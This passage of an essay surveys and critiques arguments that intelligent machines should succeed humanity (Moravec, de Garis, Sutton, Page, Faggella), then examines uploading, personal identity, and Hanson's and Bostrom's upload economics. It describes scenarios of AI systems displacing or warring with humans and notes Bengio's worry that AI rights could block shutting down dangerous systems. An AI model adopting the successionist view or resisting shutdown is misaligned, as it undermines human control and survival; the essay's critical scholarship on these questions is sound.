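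Moravec asked how many mind-children there should be, what they should know, and "who should decide their attributes," but he did not answer. These are the main questions for his scenario, because its outcome depends on what the robots are like when they escape.

### De Garis and the two camps

De Garis began to think in the 1980s about who would oppose replacement by machines. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, a philosophy article written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) asked whether humans or "artilects" (artificial intellects) should be the dominant species. He called those who would let artilects evolve freely Cosmists, because such machines would probably leave for the stars, and he called their opponents Terras, later Terrans. He was still tentative at this stage, asking whether humanity might have a duty to begin the next phase of evolution, so that refusing would be a "crime" on a cosmic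 scale. He also looked for a compromise in which the Cosmists would move to a distant planet and build their artilects there, but he saw that the Terras might still object because the artilects could come back.

De Garis spent about ten years presenting the cases for and against building artilects, or godlike machines, without choosing between them, until friends called him a hypocrite. In *The Artilect War* (2001), which he put online before it appeared in print, he sided with those who wanted to build them, writing, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist." He felt religious awe at the idea of building something godlike, and compared an artilect to a pharaoh's pyramid, as something to leave behind after death.

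Yet de Garis also wrote that "publicly I'm Terran". He wanted to warn people early enough for them to stop the Cosmists, if most of them wanted to. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath", his word for the killing of billions. He still kept building artificial brains, arguing that human-level AI was decades away and that less intelligent robots would be very useful in the meantime.

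The billions of deaths would come from a war over whether to build artilects. Terrans would decide to kill a few million Cosmists to save the human species, and would have to strike before the artilects became too strong. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves first. *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper by de Garis with the same title as the book, bases the death toll on a rising curve: 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are too few to support a forecast for the late twenty-first century, and no war since 1945 has continued the curve.

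The Extropians had heard of de Garis by then. Finney (1997) compared him with Moravec in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a post to their list. Both men expected machines to develop in space, but Moravec thought the machines would leave the Earth alone for a while, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue and attack the Cosmists. De Garis was then working on an artificial brain of a million neurons, and Finney remarked that he seemed to have a long way to go before his machines took over.

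De Garis liked to end his lectures with a vote on whether humanity should build artilects, or godlike machines, despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes. He reported that listeners who had just heard him describe the risk usually split evenly, or about 60 to 40 one way or the other. He gave no head counts, and people who attend such lectures are not typical of the public.

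### Are the machines our children?

Some writers welcomed replacement because they saw intelligent machines as humanity's children. They argued that good parents accept that their children will outlive them and may surpass them, so people should accept the same of machines. Both steps of this argument from descent are open to challenge.

Moravec had some grounds for calling the machines children. He told Platt that the robots would learn everything they knew from people, and that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours". *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) drew a loose parallel between human evolution and the development of tools, which began as sticks and stones and were now starting to have minds. He also thought that ordinary reproduction passes on the wrong things. In *Mind Children*, he observed that a person's genes usually survive in relatives, while "too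 many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us", and a machine could inherit those.

The angriest response came from Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist whose family had fled Nazi Germany when he was a boy. According to Platt, Weizenbaum complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt gave no reasoning for the remark, so it condemns the book without refuting it. The books are clearly alike in that both contemplate a world where one kind of being has given way to a supposedly better kind, but Moravec did not want anyone killed, and he did not blame any group of people for anything.

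Weizenbaum had given a better reason for doubt in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he argued that people become who they are by having a human body, depending on a mother, and growing up among others who will also die. In his view, a computer could become very intelligent without any of this, but its intelligence would remain alien to human concerns. If he was right, a machine could know everything people know and still not be their child in the sense that makes parents glad when a child surpasses them.

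Even someone who rejects that view has to explain how the machines would get human values. Babies inherit much of their parents' emotional makeup without anyone having to design it, but an arbitrary machine has only what its makers put in, on purpose or by accident. Moravec thought the first programs would act like DNA, passing on many human priorities even to very advanced robots. But in his own scenario, the machines that take over the Earth are remote descendants of ownerless robots, shaped by a long competition for matter and energy, rather than the machines people programmed to serve them. Such competition would preserve whatever traits helped a robot win, and it's not obvious that fondness for humans would be one of them.

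De Garis had made this objection before Moravec told the story to *Wired*. In 1990 de Garis expected artilects to experiment on their own structure and keep the changes that worked. Their "moral circuits" might change too, until they felt no sympathy for people and saw them as a drain on scarce materials. In the book, de Garis considered the hope that artilects would respect humans as their parents. He wrote that this might happen but that nobody could be certain of it, because people swat mosquitoes without hesitation even though a mosquito is more intricate than anything people can build.

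Parents would also have little time to raise such a child. Minsky expected mind-children to think a million times faster than people do, so half a minute would seem like a year to them and an hour like a lifetime. A parent who slept for eight hours would miss several hundred years of the child's thinking.

Today's language models partly support Moravec. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they inherit far more of human culture than any robot of 1988. But that writing records cruelty as well as kindness, and a model can imitate either. Which it tends towards depends on the further training its makers choose.

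Moravec said that the machines would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Even if the machines did turn out to be humanity's children, the two cases would differ. Parents die whether or not they have children, and there are still human beings when they do. In Moravec's scenario, the machines displace people who would otherwise have lived on and had children of their own.

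The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, now defends a version of the argument. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people could choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. His claim is more modest than Moravec's, and it weakens the argument. If people can choose whether the machines count as their children, then descent gives them no reason to welcome the machines, because making that choice already means deciding whether to welcome them.

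### Would greater minds matter more?

De Garis relied much more on the power of the machines' minds. He assumed that a being's worth grows with the power of its mind. Since artilects would be trillions of times more powerful than people, he thought a universe with only artilects would be better than one with only humans. His argument was about how much the machines would matter, whereas the young Yudkowsky was convinced for a time that they would behave well.

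De Garis wrote that, to a Cosmist, one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. He did not derive the number, but his later arithmetic suggests that it may be the ratio of a machine's processing speed to a human brain's. In his 2008 paper, he gave the brain 10¹⁵ connections, each signalling at most about ten times a second, or 10¹⁶ bits a second in total. A hand-held device that stored one bit on each atom and switched each atom in a quadrillionth of a second would process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, which is 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion, times as many.

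The same paper noted that the best supercomputers of 2008 had nearly reached the brain's processing speed but were "far from being intelligent by human standards". If worth were proportional to processing speed, each of them would already have been worth almost as much as a person, which nobody believes, including de Garis. He would need to measure something else, such as understanding or depth of feeling, but he offered no way to do so.

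The underlying idea is harder to dismiss than the number. Most people think a human life matters more than a mouse's, partly because humans can think, plan and love in ways that mice can't. It seems arbitrary to stop the scale at the human level. But most people reject the idea that a genius has a greater right to live than someone of ordinary intelligence. They could hold both views consistently if there is a threshold above which all minds count equally. Humans would be above it, so an artilect's extra power would not entitle it to take their place.

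De Garis's best argument for building artilects was a thought experiment. In his book he asked readers to imagine a godlike alien who visits the Earth three billion years ago, when bacteria are the only life. The alien alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell. There will be no plants or animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. If that is a tragedy, he thought, it would also be a tragedy for humans to refuse to build artilects, even though the rise of multi-celled creatures "was no picnic for the bacteria".

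The comparison leaves out what makes replacing humans objectionable. As far as anyone knows, bacteria feel and want nothing, so they lost nothing they cared about, whereas people have plans and children they love. Bacteria also thrived alongside later forms of life, and they still vastly outnumber animals and live inside most of them. Readers can see the loss in the alien's case only because they know what came later. De Garis admitted that humans are "too dumb to know" what the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth would be, so they also can't know that there would be one.

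He added that human survival hardly matters in a universe of so many stars, and that "the universe wouldn't give a damn" if the human race were wiped out. But the same reasoning would make artilects unimportant too, since even an asteroid-sized machine is tiny compared with a galaxy.

Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who writes about AI, has proposed criteria for an acceptable replacement for humanity. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. Moravec expressed a similar idea when he told Platt that "expanded possibilities" were the most productive thing he could work towards.

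Faggella's position improves on de Garis's because it requires more than sheer capacity. An unconscious machine that took over the galaxy would fail his standard. But his position is very easy to agree with, since anyone would by definition be glad of a successor they gladly preferred. It is harder to know whether a given machine qualifies before it is too powerful to remove. Faggella seems to accept this. In 2025 he told *Wired* that, if anything, he was arguing for slower progress in AI so that people could get the direction right.

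### No loyalty to DNA

*No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a *New Yorker* review of Moravec's *Mind Children*, took its title from a remark of Moravec's. The idea behind the remark is that people value themselves for their thinking, feelings and culture. If other materials could support all of these, then having cells and genes gives humans no special claim to the future. Moravec wrote that people were "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture", and he wanted to free the culture from the biology.

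Leithauser was open to this but noticed that Moravec's choice of words assumed that machines could have what people value, which he needed to show. Early in the book, Moravec describes a robot with two kinds of internal signal, one for success and one for trouble, which he calls "pleasure" and "pain". He later drops the quotation marks and writes that a dangerous robot would become "shy" of people if a detector sent it a pain signal whenever they were near. Nobody supposes that a thermostat suffers, though it also responds to a signal that something is wrong.

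Leithauser also suspected that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that a being who could not die would not be human. He argued that readers understand *Hamlet* and *Gilgamesh* because they share the characters' helplessness before death. He had a point about how much would be lost with immortality, but his argument is no defence of DNA, because it applies equally to humans who become immortal through medicine and keep all their genes.

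The best-known recent statement of Moravec's view comes from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, as reported by the physicist Max Tegmark in *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark recalled Page arguing with Elon Musk late into the night at a party in 2015. By Tegmark's account, Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. When Musk asked why he was so confident, Page accused him of being "specieist", of treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they were based on silicon rather than carbon. Musk has told the story too, but he took part in the argument and competes with Google, so Tegmark's account is better evidence, though it is still one listener's summary.

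The word "specieist" is meant to recall racism, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander examined the comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He imagined that astronomers detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander bet that if humans found a clever way to defeat them, even Page would say to use it. He added that nobody calls Native Americans racist for having wanted English colonists not to wipe them out.

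The example shows that the argument about DNA confuses whether machines deserve equal consideration with whether they may replace people. A person can agree that carbon has no special value, and that a conscious machine would deserve as much consideration as a human, and still object to being killed or pushed aside. Equal consideration gives machines a claim to exist, but not to take everyone else's place. Alexander concluded that rights to life, liberty and property settle the matter, and that he would be most willing to accept successors that had no wish to replace people by force.

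Moravec's takeover would take lives, even if he could defend it as painless, and he did not suggest that anyone would ask the victims first.

### Would the successors be conscious?

All these arguments are much weaker if the machines feel nothing. Descendants who experience nothing would not enjoy their inheritance, and even the greatest mind would have no value to itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a future full of economic and technical marvels with nobody to benefit from them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children.

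Moravec had thought about this since high school, when he challenged a fellow student to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. It is hard to name the point at which the humanness would disappear, and many philosophers take this as a reason to believe that a machine could be conscious. But the machine in the example is a piece-by-piece copy of a human brain. The robots of Moravec's future are engineered from scratch and then shaped by competition, so we can't infer from the example whether they would feel anything.

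His other answer was that a robot could act as if it were conscious and say that it was, and nobody could then prove otherwise. Platt thought this sidestepped the issue. The answer looks less persuasive now than in 1995, because a language model trained on what people have written about their feelings will produce fluent sentences about its own, whether or not it has any.

Minsky had "no patience" with doubts of this kind. He thought that every philosophical proof that machines can't feel or understand relies on a hidden assumption of a "magical spark" with no detectable properties. He believed people think well because their brains contain many different processes, so when one gets stuck, another can take over, and that a machine with enough such processes would seem conscious to anyone. He may have been right about the proofs, but their failure would show only that some machines might be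 conscious. To welcome replacement, one needs to know that the particular machines that replace humans would be conscious.

Alexander wrote that consciousness might be a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete people would have it. Or it might belong to only a few of the many useful ways of processing information, in which case the machines that outcompeted people might well lack it. He also asked whether the machines would be distinct individuals and whether they would care about art and philosophy. A machine built for some other purpose would still study physics, because physics is useful for almost anything. But music may be an accident of how human brains evolved, and a machine under pressure to be efficient might have no use for it.

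People could also be wrong in the other direction and mistreat machines that do feel. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, warned in a 2025 *Science* article with Eric Elmoznino that many people will come to believe AI systems are conscious, whether or not they are, and may then want to give them rights. A right to continued existence would be especially risky, because it could prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. Bengio would prefer to build AI that works, and seems, more like a tool. This would avoid both mistakes for a time, but it would rule out the successors that Moravec and Faggella hope for.

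### From inevitable to good

Moravec compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He told Platt that progress "is inflicted on people", just as natural evolution is, and that those who disliked it would get used to it. De Garis included several similar claims in his list of Cosmist arguments, saying that curiosity is in human genes, that the robot industry will be too large to stop, and that the American and Chinese armed forces can't risk letting each other get ahead.

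Even if all of these claims are true, they are only predictions. To conclude that people should welcome the machines, one must also assume that people should welcome whatever they can't prevent, and that is false. Everyone will die, and most people are glad that doctors delay it. Even if succession were certain, people would still have much to decide about when it happened, what the successors were like and how they treated the people still alive.

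Neither Moravec nor de Garis fully believed that replacement was inevitable. Moravec said that progress is inflicted on people, but a moment later he defended it as a matter of free choice, because nobody would have to buy a robot. He also thought that well-written laws would determine the outcome, so people evidently had some influence over it. In 1990 de Garis considered a worldwide ban on advanced artilects, which he thought would need at least a rudimentary world government. Eleven years later he published a warning so that people could choose to stop the Cosmists, which would have been pointless if they had no choice.

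Sutton has given the most careful recent version of this argument. In a 2023 talk at a conference in Shanghai, titled *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for the succession and not resist it. In the 2025 interview he gave four reasons to expect it: no single authority speaks for humanity or can decide how the world should be run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and in the long run the most intelligent beings gain resources and power. He concluded that power would pass to AIs or to AI-enhanced people.

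Sutton's claim about authority is true today but may not stay true. Rival governments have sometimes agreed to hold back, as when they banned biological weapons in 1972, although the Soviet Union then cheated on a large scale. His claim about power is also uncertain. The cleverest people seldom run countries, and rulers rely on armies, laws and loyalty. The gap between species is a better comparison for superintelligence, and it supports his claim much more strongly, since chimpanzees now survive largely where humans let them. His forecast is therefore reasonable but not certain, and the four reasons do not support his separate advice not to resist.

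Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, held almost the same premises as Moravec but took the opposite attitude. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he pointed out that natural selection operates on anything that varies, passes on its traits and differs in how well it spreads, even without genes. AI systems will meet these conditions as companies and armies copy the ones that perform best and discard the rest. But selection favors whatever spreads, whether or not it is good, including deception and the pursuit of power. Hendrycks therefore saw this evolutionary pressure as a danger that people should counteract through the design of AI systems and cooperation between their makers.

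His paper is the most direct answer to the genetic takeover argument. If Moravec was right about how machines would evolve, that is a reason to expect successors that are good at surviving but might have no other merit.

### How far has the idea spread, and why?

Nobody has measured how many people hold successionist views. The known supporters are a few prominent people and a loose online following. Some of these online supporters call themselves effective accelerationists and want AI to advance as fast as possible. According to a press report that Alexander quoted, one of their websites included the line "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Faggella held symposia on the worthy successor in 2025. About a hundred people came to the one that *Wired* attended, in a San Francisco mansion that June. Some of the guests worked in AI, but attendance does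 not show agreement. The idea matters mainly because a few people who take it seriously have money or standing in the field.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, proposed in 2025 that the idea of welcoming replacement spreads because it is comforting. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good, to be on the winning side, and to believe that technical progress makes life better. This conflict is painful, and a story in which replacement is noble, or at least destined, removes the discomfort and makes the builders heroes. Kulveit suggested that people try out many combinations of old ideas, and the ones that relieve the tension catch on. He did not claim that anyone designs such stories for this purpose.

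This could explain why a belief is popular among AI developers whether or not it is true. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but he mostly did not argue against it. The same kind of explanation can be used against other beliefs. Someone could say that people expect AI to destroy the world because it is exciting to have a terrible secret.

The theory fits the early writers unevenly. Moravec was devoted to robots from early childhood, long before he had any guilt to relieve, and when Platt asked why human transcendence made him so happy, he joked that his endorphin levels must have been "misadjusted early on in life". De Garis felt exactly the conflict Kulveit describes, because he wanted to build artilects but thought they might exterminate his grandchildren. Becoming a Cosmist did not comfort him, however, and he wrote that he still lay awake looking for a way to avoid the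 war.

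## Could people escape obsolescence by uploading or enhancing themselves?

Most Extropians did not share Moravec's willingness to let machines replace humanity. They hoped to keep up with the machines by becoming machines themselves, so that only the human body would become obsolete. Even Moravec wanted this for himself. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) presented uploading as his answer to "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken in every area" by superintelligent machines. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) added that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

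### Merging with the machines

More had built this hope into his 1990 definition of transhumanism, in which he wrote of continuing the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form" (quoted in his *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*). His Extropian Principles, which he revised several times, were more specific. In the January 1996 version, he listed uploading among the long-term ways to conquer death and predicted that people would end up "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis". In the 1998 version, he wrote instead of "integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves", which makes it clearer that the person is supposed to continue. He also called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence".

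Both versions leave the decision to individuals, who would experiment on themselves and accept the risks. Extropians would let other people live as they chose, but that freedom would not protect them from competing with posthumans for work, land or energy.

Kurzweil made the idea of merging with machines famous. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that by the end of the twenty-first century there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described robots the size of blood cells that would enter the brain through its capillaries and link its neurons to computers. People would increasingly think with the machine part, which would keep improving while the biological part stayed much the same.

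If the machine part of a merged being started out as powerful as the brain and doubled in power every year, after twenty years it would be about a million times as powerful, and the brain would do about a millionth of the thinking. Losing the brain would then make almost no difference to what the being could do, but it would raise the same question as uploading, which is whether the being would still be the same person.

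Moravec concluded that biological enhancement would not be enough and that the mind had to leave the brain. Genetic engineers might design people with better brains, but those brains would still be made of neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second, while computer components of the 1980s already switched billions of times. Protein is also a poor material for life in space, because it tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. A genetically engineered superhuman would therefore be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Moving a living brain into a robot body would not help much either, because the person's intelligence would be just as limited as before.

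To escape obsolescence, people would also have to upload or enhance themselves in time. That is why a list member called den Otter demanded to transcend before any AI did. It is also one reason Vinge preferred amplifying human intelligence to building independent machines.

### Moravec's operation

Moravec described the transfer as surgery on a patient who stays awake. In the 1989 version, a robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how brains are built to write a program that models this layer, then runs it on a computer beside the operating table.

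The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue. Patient and surgeon compare the two sets of outputs on a screen, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly. The patient then presses a button, and electrodes in the hand replace the living layer's signals with the program's. A small part of the patient's nervous system is now a simulation. The patient presses and releases the button several times and should feel no difference.

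Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still reacts to its inputs, but nothing uses its output, so the surgeon's hand removes it and sinks a fraction of a millimetre deeper. This continues until the skull is empty. When the surgeon lifts the hand out, the body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient opens a new pair of eyes in a body of the style and colour he or she chose.

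In the 1986 version, the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 860 million clumps. At one clump a second, the operation would last 27 years. A real surgeon would have to replace thousands of clumps at once, so the patient could test very few of them.

Moravec also proposed quicker and gentler methods. One would scan the whole brain at once. Another would connect a computer to the nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, where it would learn to imitate both halves and take over from them as they aged. In a third, a computer worn like a pair of glasses would record its owner's behaviour for years, learn to predict it, and take over the owner's life after death. This last method copies only behaviour. Programs trained on someone's messages can already imitate that person's writing, but hardly anyone thinks such a program is the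 person.

### Is the upload the same person?

Moravec himself stated the main objection to uploading. On this objection, the copy may believe that it is the patient, but it is only a "self-deluded imposter", and if the copying destroyed the original, the patient is dead. He called the theory behind the objection body identity, because it defines a person by the matter of a particular body. He preferred pattern identity, which defines a person by the pattern and process in the head and body and treats the rest as "mere jelly". On this view, the person survives if the process continues.

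He defended this with a thought experiment about a matter transmitter, which takes a traveller apart atom by atom and radios the description to a receiver, where another machine builds a duplicate from local atoms. If the receiver is off, the traveller dies. Even with the receiver on, it can seem that the traveller dies and the duplicate is somebody else. If there were two receivers, it would also be hard to say which duplicate was the traveller.

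Moravec argued that the original and the copy would both be the same person. He compared a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books contain it and survives until the last copy is gone. But two duplicates would begin to have different experiences and gradually become two people. In his view, nothing would be lost if one were destroyed as soon as the copy arrived, but the loss would grow with time, and destroying one after a year would be murder. He therefore thought that someone with a recent backup should not be very afraid of dying, and that any remaining fear was left over from the time when only one copy of each person existed.

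The comparison with a sentence leaves out that each copy of a person would want to go on living. Suppose a clinic scans a patient without harming her, starts the upload, and an hour later comes to dispose of the original. Moravec's rule implies that she would lose only the hour in which she and the upload had diverged, but she would surely think she was losing her whole future.

In *Who am I + What am I*, Kurzweil (2023) writes that if someone woke him to say that he now had a more durable copy and no longer needed his old body, he would "beg to differ". He argues that a copy made while he slept would be a second person, and that destroying him afterwards would be the end of him. He then extends the argument to gradual replacement, which also leaves a new Kurzweil and no old one, and so must also be the end of him. Yet the body replaces its own matter all the time, which would mean that he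 is constantly ending, a puzzle he leaves unsolved.

His argument is weakest where it treats gradual replacement and an instant scan as equivalent because they have the same result. In gradual replacement, a single stream of thought continues throughout, and there are never two people who could each claim to be the patient. Anyone who thinks continuity matters can therefore accept Moravec's slow operation and refuse the instant scan. Kurzweil also exaggerates how completely the body renews itself. Most neurons last a lifetime, and so does most of their DNA. But much of the rest of a neuron is replaced, and nobody thinks this kills its owner, so body identity can't require people to keep all the same atoms.

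Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, saw a different problem with Moravec's slow operation, which he found horrific. In his February 1990 review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, he suggested that the patient might not notice losing a small part of the brain. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would be left to notice anything, and awareness could fade away however well the computer performed afterwards.

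People can fail to notice such losses. Some patients who go blind through brain damage insist that they can see, but they walk into furniture. Moravec's patient would show no such sign, because the program would send the right signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would say that everything felt normal whether or not it did. The button can therefore test only how the simulation behaves, not whether it feels anything. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers used the same fact to argue that awareness would probably persist. If it faded during such an operation, a perfectly rational person would go on sincerely describing bright colours and sharp pains while experiencing almost nothing, and he found such a complete break between experience and belief implausible. His argument makes it reasonable to hope that a patient would survive, but nobody could confirm this by having the operation.

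Even on Moravec's own theory, the uploaded person might not last long. He expected uploads to edit their memories and exchange them with others, until "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) added a commercial reason for uploads to change. They would have to compete with AIs to earn a living, and would pay for memory and computing time as people now pay for food and rent. He estimated that a human mind would need 10¹⁵ bits of storage, and that the simulated body and surroundings that keep it sane might need a thousand times as much. An AI of equal intelligence could probably do without these, so its storage might cost a thousandth as much.

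Moravec compared an upload among AIs to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, the upload would first give up most of its simulated body and then replace its ways of thinking with programs bought from the AIs. Moravec admitted that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". The anti-technology writer Filiss argued in *Uploading* that this refuted pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern. He had a point, because on that view changing all of the pattern should destroy the person. Moravec could reply that a woman of sixty has little in common with the girl she was at six, and is still the same person. But a girl doesn't usually replace parts of her mind to stay economically competitive.

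### The wages of a copy

Hanson (1994) worked out the economics of this competition in *If Uploads Come First*, published in More's magazine. He assumed that uploading would arrive before anyone could build human-level AI. He compared uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language the program is written in can do this without understanding the program. Similarly, scientists might learn how small units of the brain behave, and copy a whole brain, long before they understood how it thinks.

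The upload could then be copied again, and each copy would be a trained adult ready to work. Hanson imagined an upload who is a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. If wages are high, the copy could even start life in debt and pay for its own computer out of its earnings. She could keep making copies until wages for contract lawyers fell to the lowest she would accept. A few such uploads would be enough to lower wages across the profession, unless they conspired to keep them up. Many lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working might be copies of one woman.

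How far wages could fall depends on the cost of running a copy. Hanson gave no rate at which this cost would decline, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that one copy costs $100,000 a year to run at first, and that the cost halves every 18 months:

| Years after the first upload | Yearly cost of running one copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $25,000 |
| 6 | $6,250 |
| 9 | about $1,560 |
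| 12 | about $390 |
| 15 | about $98 |

In fifteen years, the cost of a copy halves ten times, falling by a factor of 1,024. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. The cost of a copy falls below that line after about ten years and is less than a tenth of it by the fifteenth. The slower trend in *After Life*, a thousandfold fall every twenty years, would delay this by only a few years.

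Wages need not fall as quickly as costs, because factories would have to build the computers and copies would have to learn jobs. Hanson expected jobs that need a human body to last longer, so janitors would be safer than programmers. Wages would also stop falling if no capable upload would work for less. But he doubted this limit would last, because the uploads who accepted the lowest wages would make the most copies, and the copies would share their values. Before long, most uploads would value life "even when life is hard or short".

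An upload's life might be strange as well as poor. Hanson calculated that an upload could have a body 7 millimetres tall and move and think about 260 times faster than a human. Billions of these people could live in a single high-rise, given enough power and cooling.

Biological humans could still do well if they owned something other than their own labour. Each copy would spend much of its wage on its computer, and that money would go to whoever had financed it. Total wealth would grow quickly, and Hanson thought that people with shares, property or loans to uploads could stop working and "get richer and richer". He advised readers to diversify their investments, save more, and look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. In a remark in *Racing Toward The Spike*, he also said that an upload who limited its copying might turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth" for its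 few descendants.

Hanson found the prospect of uploading exciting and thought it could make almost everyone better off. He did not pity the poor copies, because they would have chosen many poorer lives over one richer life, much as parents accept the expense of children. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax uploads and compensate the losers, though he admitted that, measured per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He opposed delay because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, which would make the eventual change more sudden. The first few uploads could then fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance.

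Hanson's optimism about ordinary people is hard to reconcile with his claim that most wealth would still consist of people's ability to work, since uploads would make that ability nearly worthless. Selling future wages in advance would help only until buyers foresaw the fall in wages, after which they would pay very little. People with no savings would therefore depend on the tax, and Hanson conceded that political systems often fail to compensate losers.

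He was also not very worried that uploads would rebel. He argued that short people don't kill tall people because the two groups live and work together, and he recommended integrating uploads into society in the same way. But short people don't owe most of their wages to tall people. Tenants have rebelled against absentee landlords fairly often, and a poor, fast-thinking majority that paid a rich, idle minority might do the same.

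Hanson's premise that uploads would come before AI now looks unlikely. AI has advanced very quickly, while nobody has come close to uploading a person. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has only about 140,000 neurons. But the economic argument depends much less on this premise than on cheap copying, and AI programs are even easier to copy than uploads would be. Hanson recommended the same financial precautions in case AI came first. He judged that ordinary people's descendants would become "a rich but marginalized lineage", so owning capital might keep them out of poverty but would not prevent their obsolescence.

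### Success without anyone to enjoy it

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, which he had circulated in draft since 2001, Bostrom (2004) took Hanson's analysis further and reached a much darker conclusion. He asked what competition among posthumans would favour in the long run. He argued that the fact that evolution produced minds, love and art does not show that it will probably go on producing things of value. Its past success may have been luck, and only the descendants of the lucky are around to judge it.

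His first scenario begins with uploads hiring out parts of their own thinking. An upload might stop doing arithmetic because it can buy better arithmetic from a specialist company, and later hire one module to put its thoughts into words and another to manage its assets and make its decisions. Each purchase saves money, so uploads who insist on doing their own thinking, as some people knit their own cardigans, lose business to those who don't. In the end nothing in the economy may be conscious, an outcome his later book calls a "Disneyland without children". Corporations are complex and pursue goals, but few people believe that a corporation feels anything apart from what its members feel, and the same might be true of these combinations of modules.

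Bostrom did not claim that this would happen. Minds roughly like human ones might be the most efficient, because modules have to fit together. Economists' work on why firms exist, which he referred to, offers some support for this. Companies employ people permanently partly because negotiating a contract for every small task would cost too much, and a mind might keep doing its own arithmetic for the same reason. Nobody knows whether this advantage would be large enough to favor human-like minds, or whether a mind that relied on outside modules for most of its abilities would stop being conscious.

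In Bostrom's second scenario, everyone remains conscious but nobody has any fun. People dance, joke and play partly because these habits helped their ancestors reproduce. In an economy of copied minds, the most successful workers might be those who did nothing but dull, intense work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom considered whether play might survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, but doubted it because uploads would not need to attract mates and auditors could assess their abilities more efficiently than others could by watching them at a party.

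Population growth creates the pressure in both scenarios. Incomes have risen for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations, but uploads might double their numbers in days. Even settling space at the speed of light could not keep up. If uploads doubled only once a year, their numbers would grow a billionfold between the end of year 1 and the end of year 31 of expansion, while the volume of space within their reach would grow about thirty thousandfold.

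Hanson had predicted much of this. He also expected selection to eliminate "frills" that did not pay for themselves, but he remained cheerful. He judged the future partly by the choices of the uploads themselves, who would value their hard lives, whereas Bostrom judged it by what people value now. Hanson's standard is fairer to beings unlike us, but it gives the wrong answer if the workers are not conscious, because they then have no welfare to consider. It also gives the wrong answer if competition has selected workers for wanting to work, because their contentment then shows only that the selection succeeded.

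The two also disagreed about the rich minority. Bostrom doubted that "eudaemonic" beings, which keep consciousness and enjoy things for their own sake, could protect their property forever from more efficient competitors. Even if they could, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because others would have used up nearly all the resources of space for nothing worthwhile. Someone who cares more about the people who actually exist than about filling the galaxy with happy ones might think the minority had done quite well.

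### Bostrom's single authority

Bostrom first considered preventing ruthless competitors from arising. He thought this was hopeless, since some people alive now would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. The alternative was to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that keep them. But a country that did this would become less productive than its rivals and would eventually lose to them. He concluded that only a singleton, a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. Because it would have no outside competitors, it could protect things that gave no competitive advantage.

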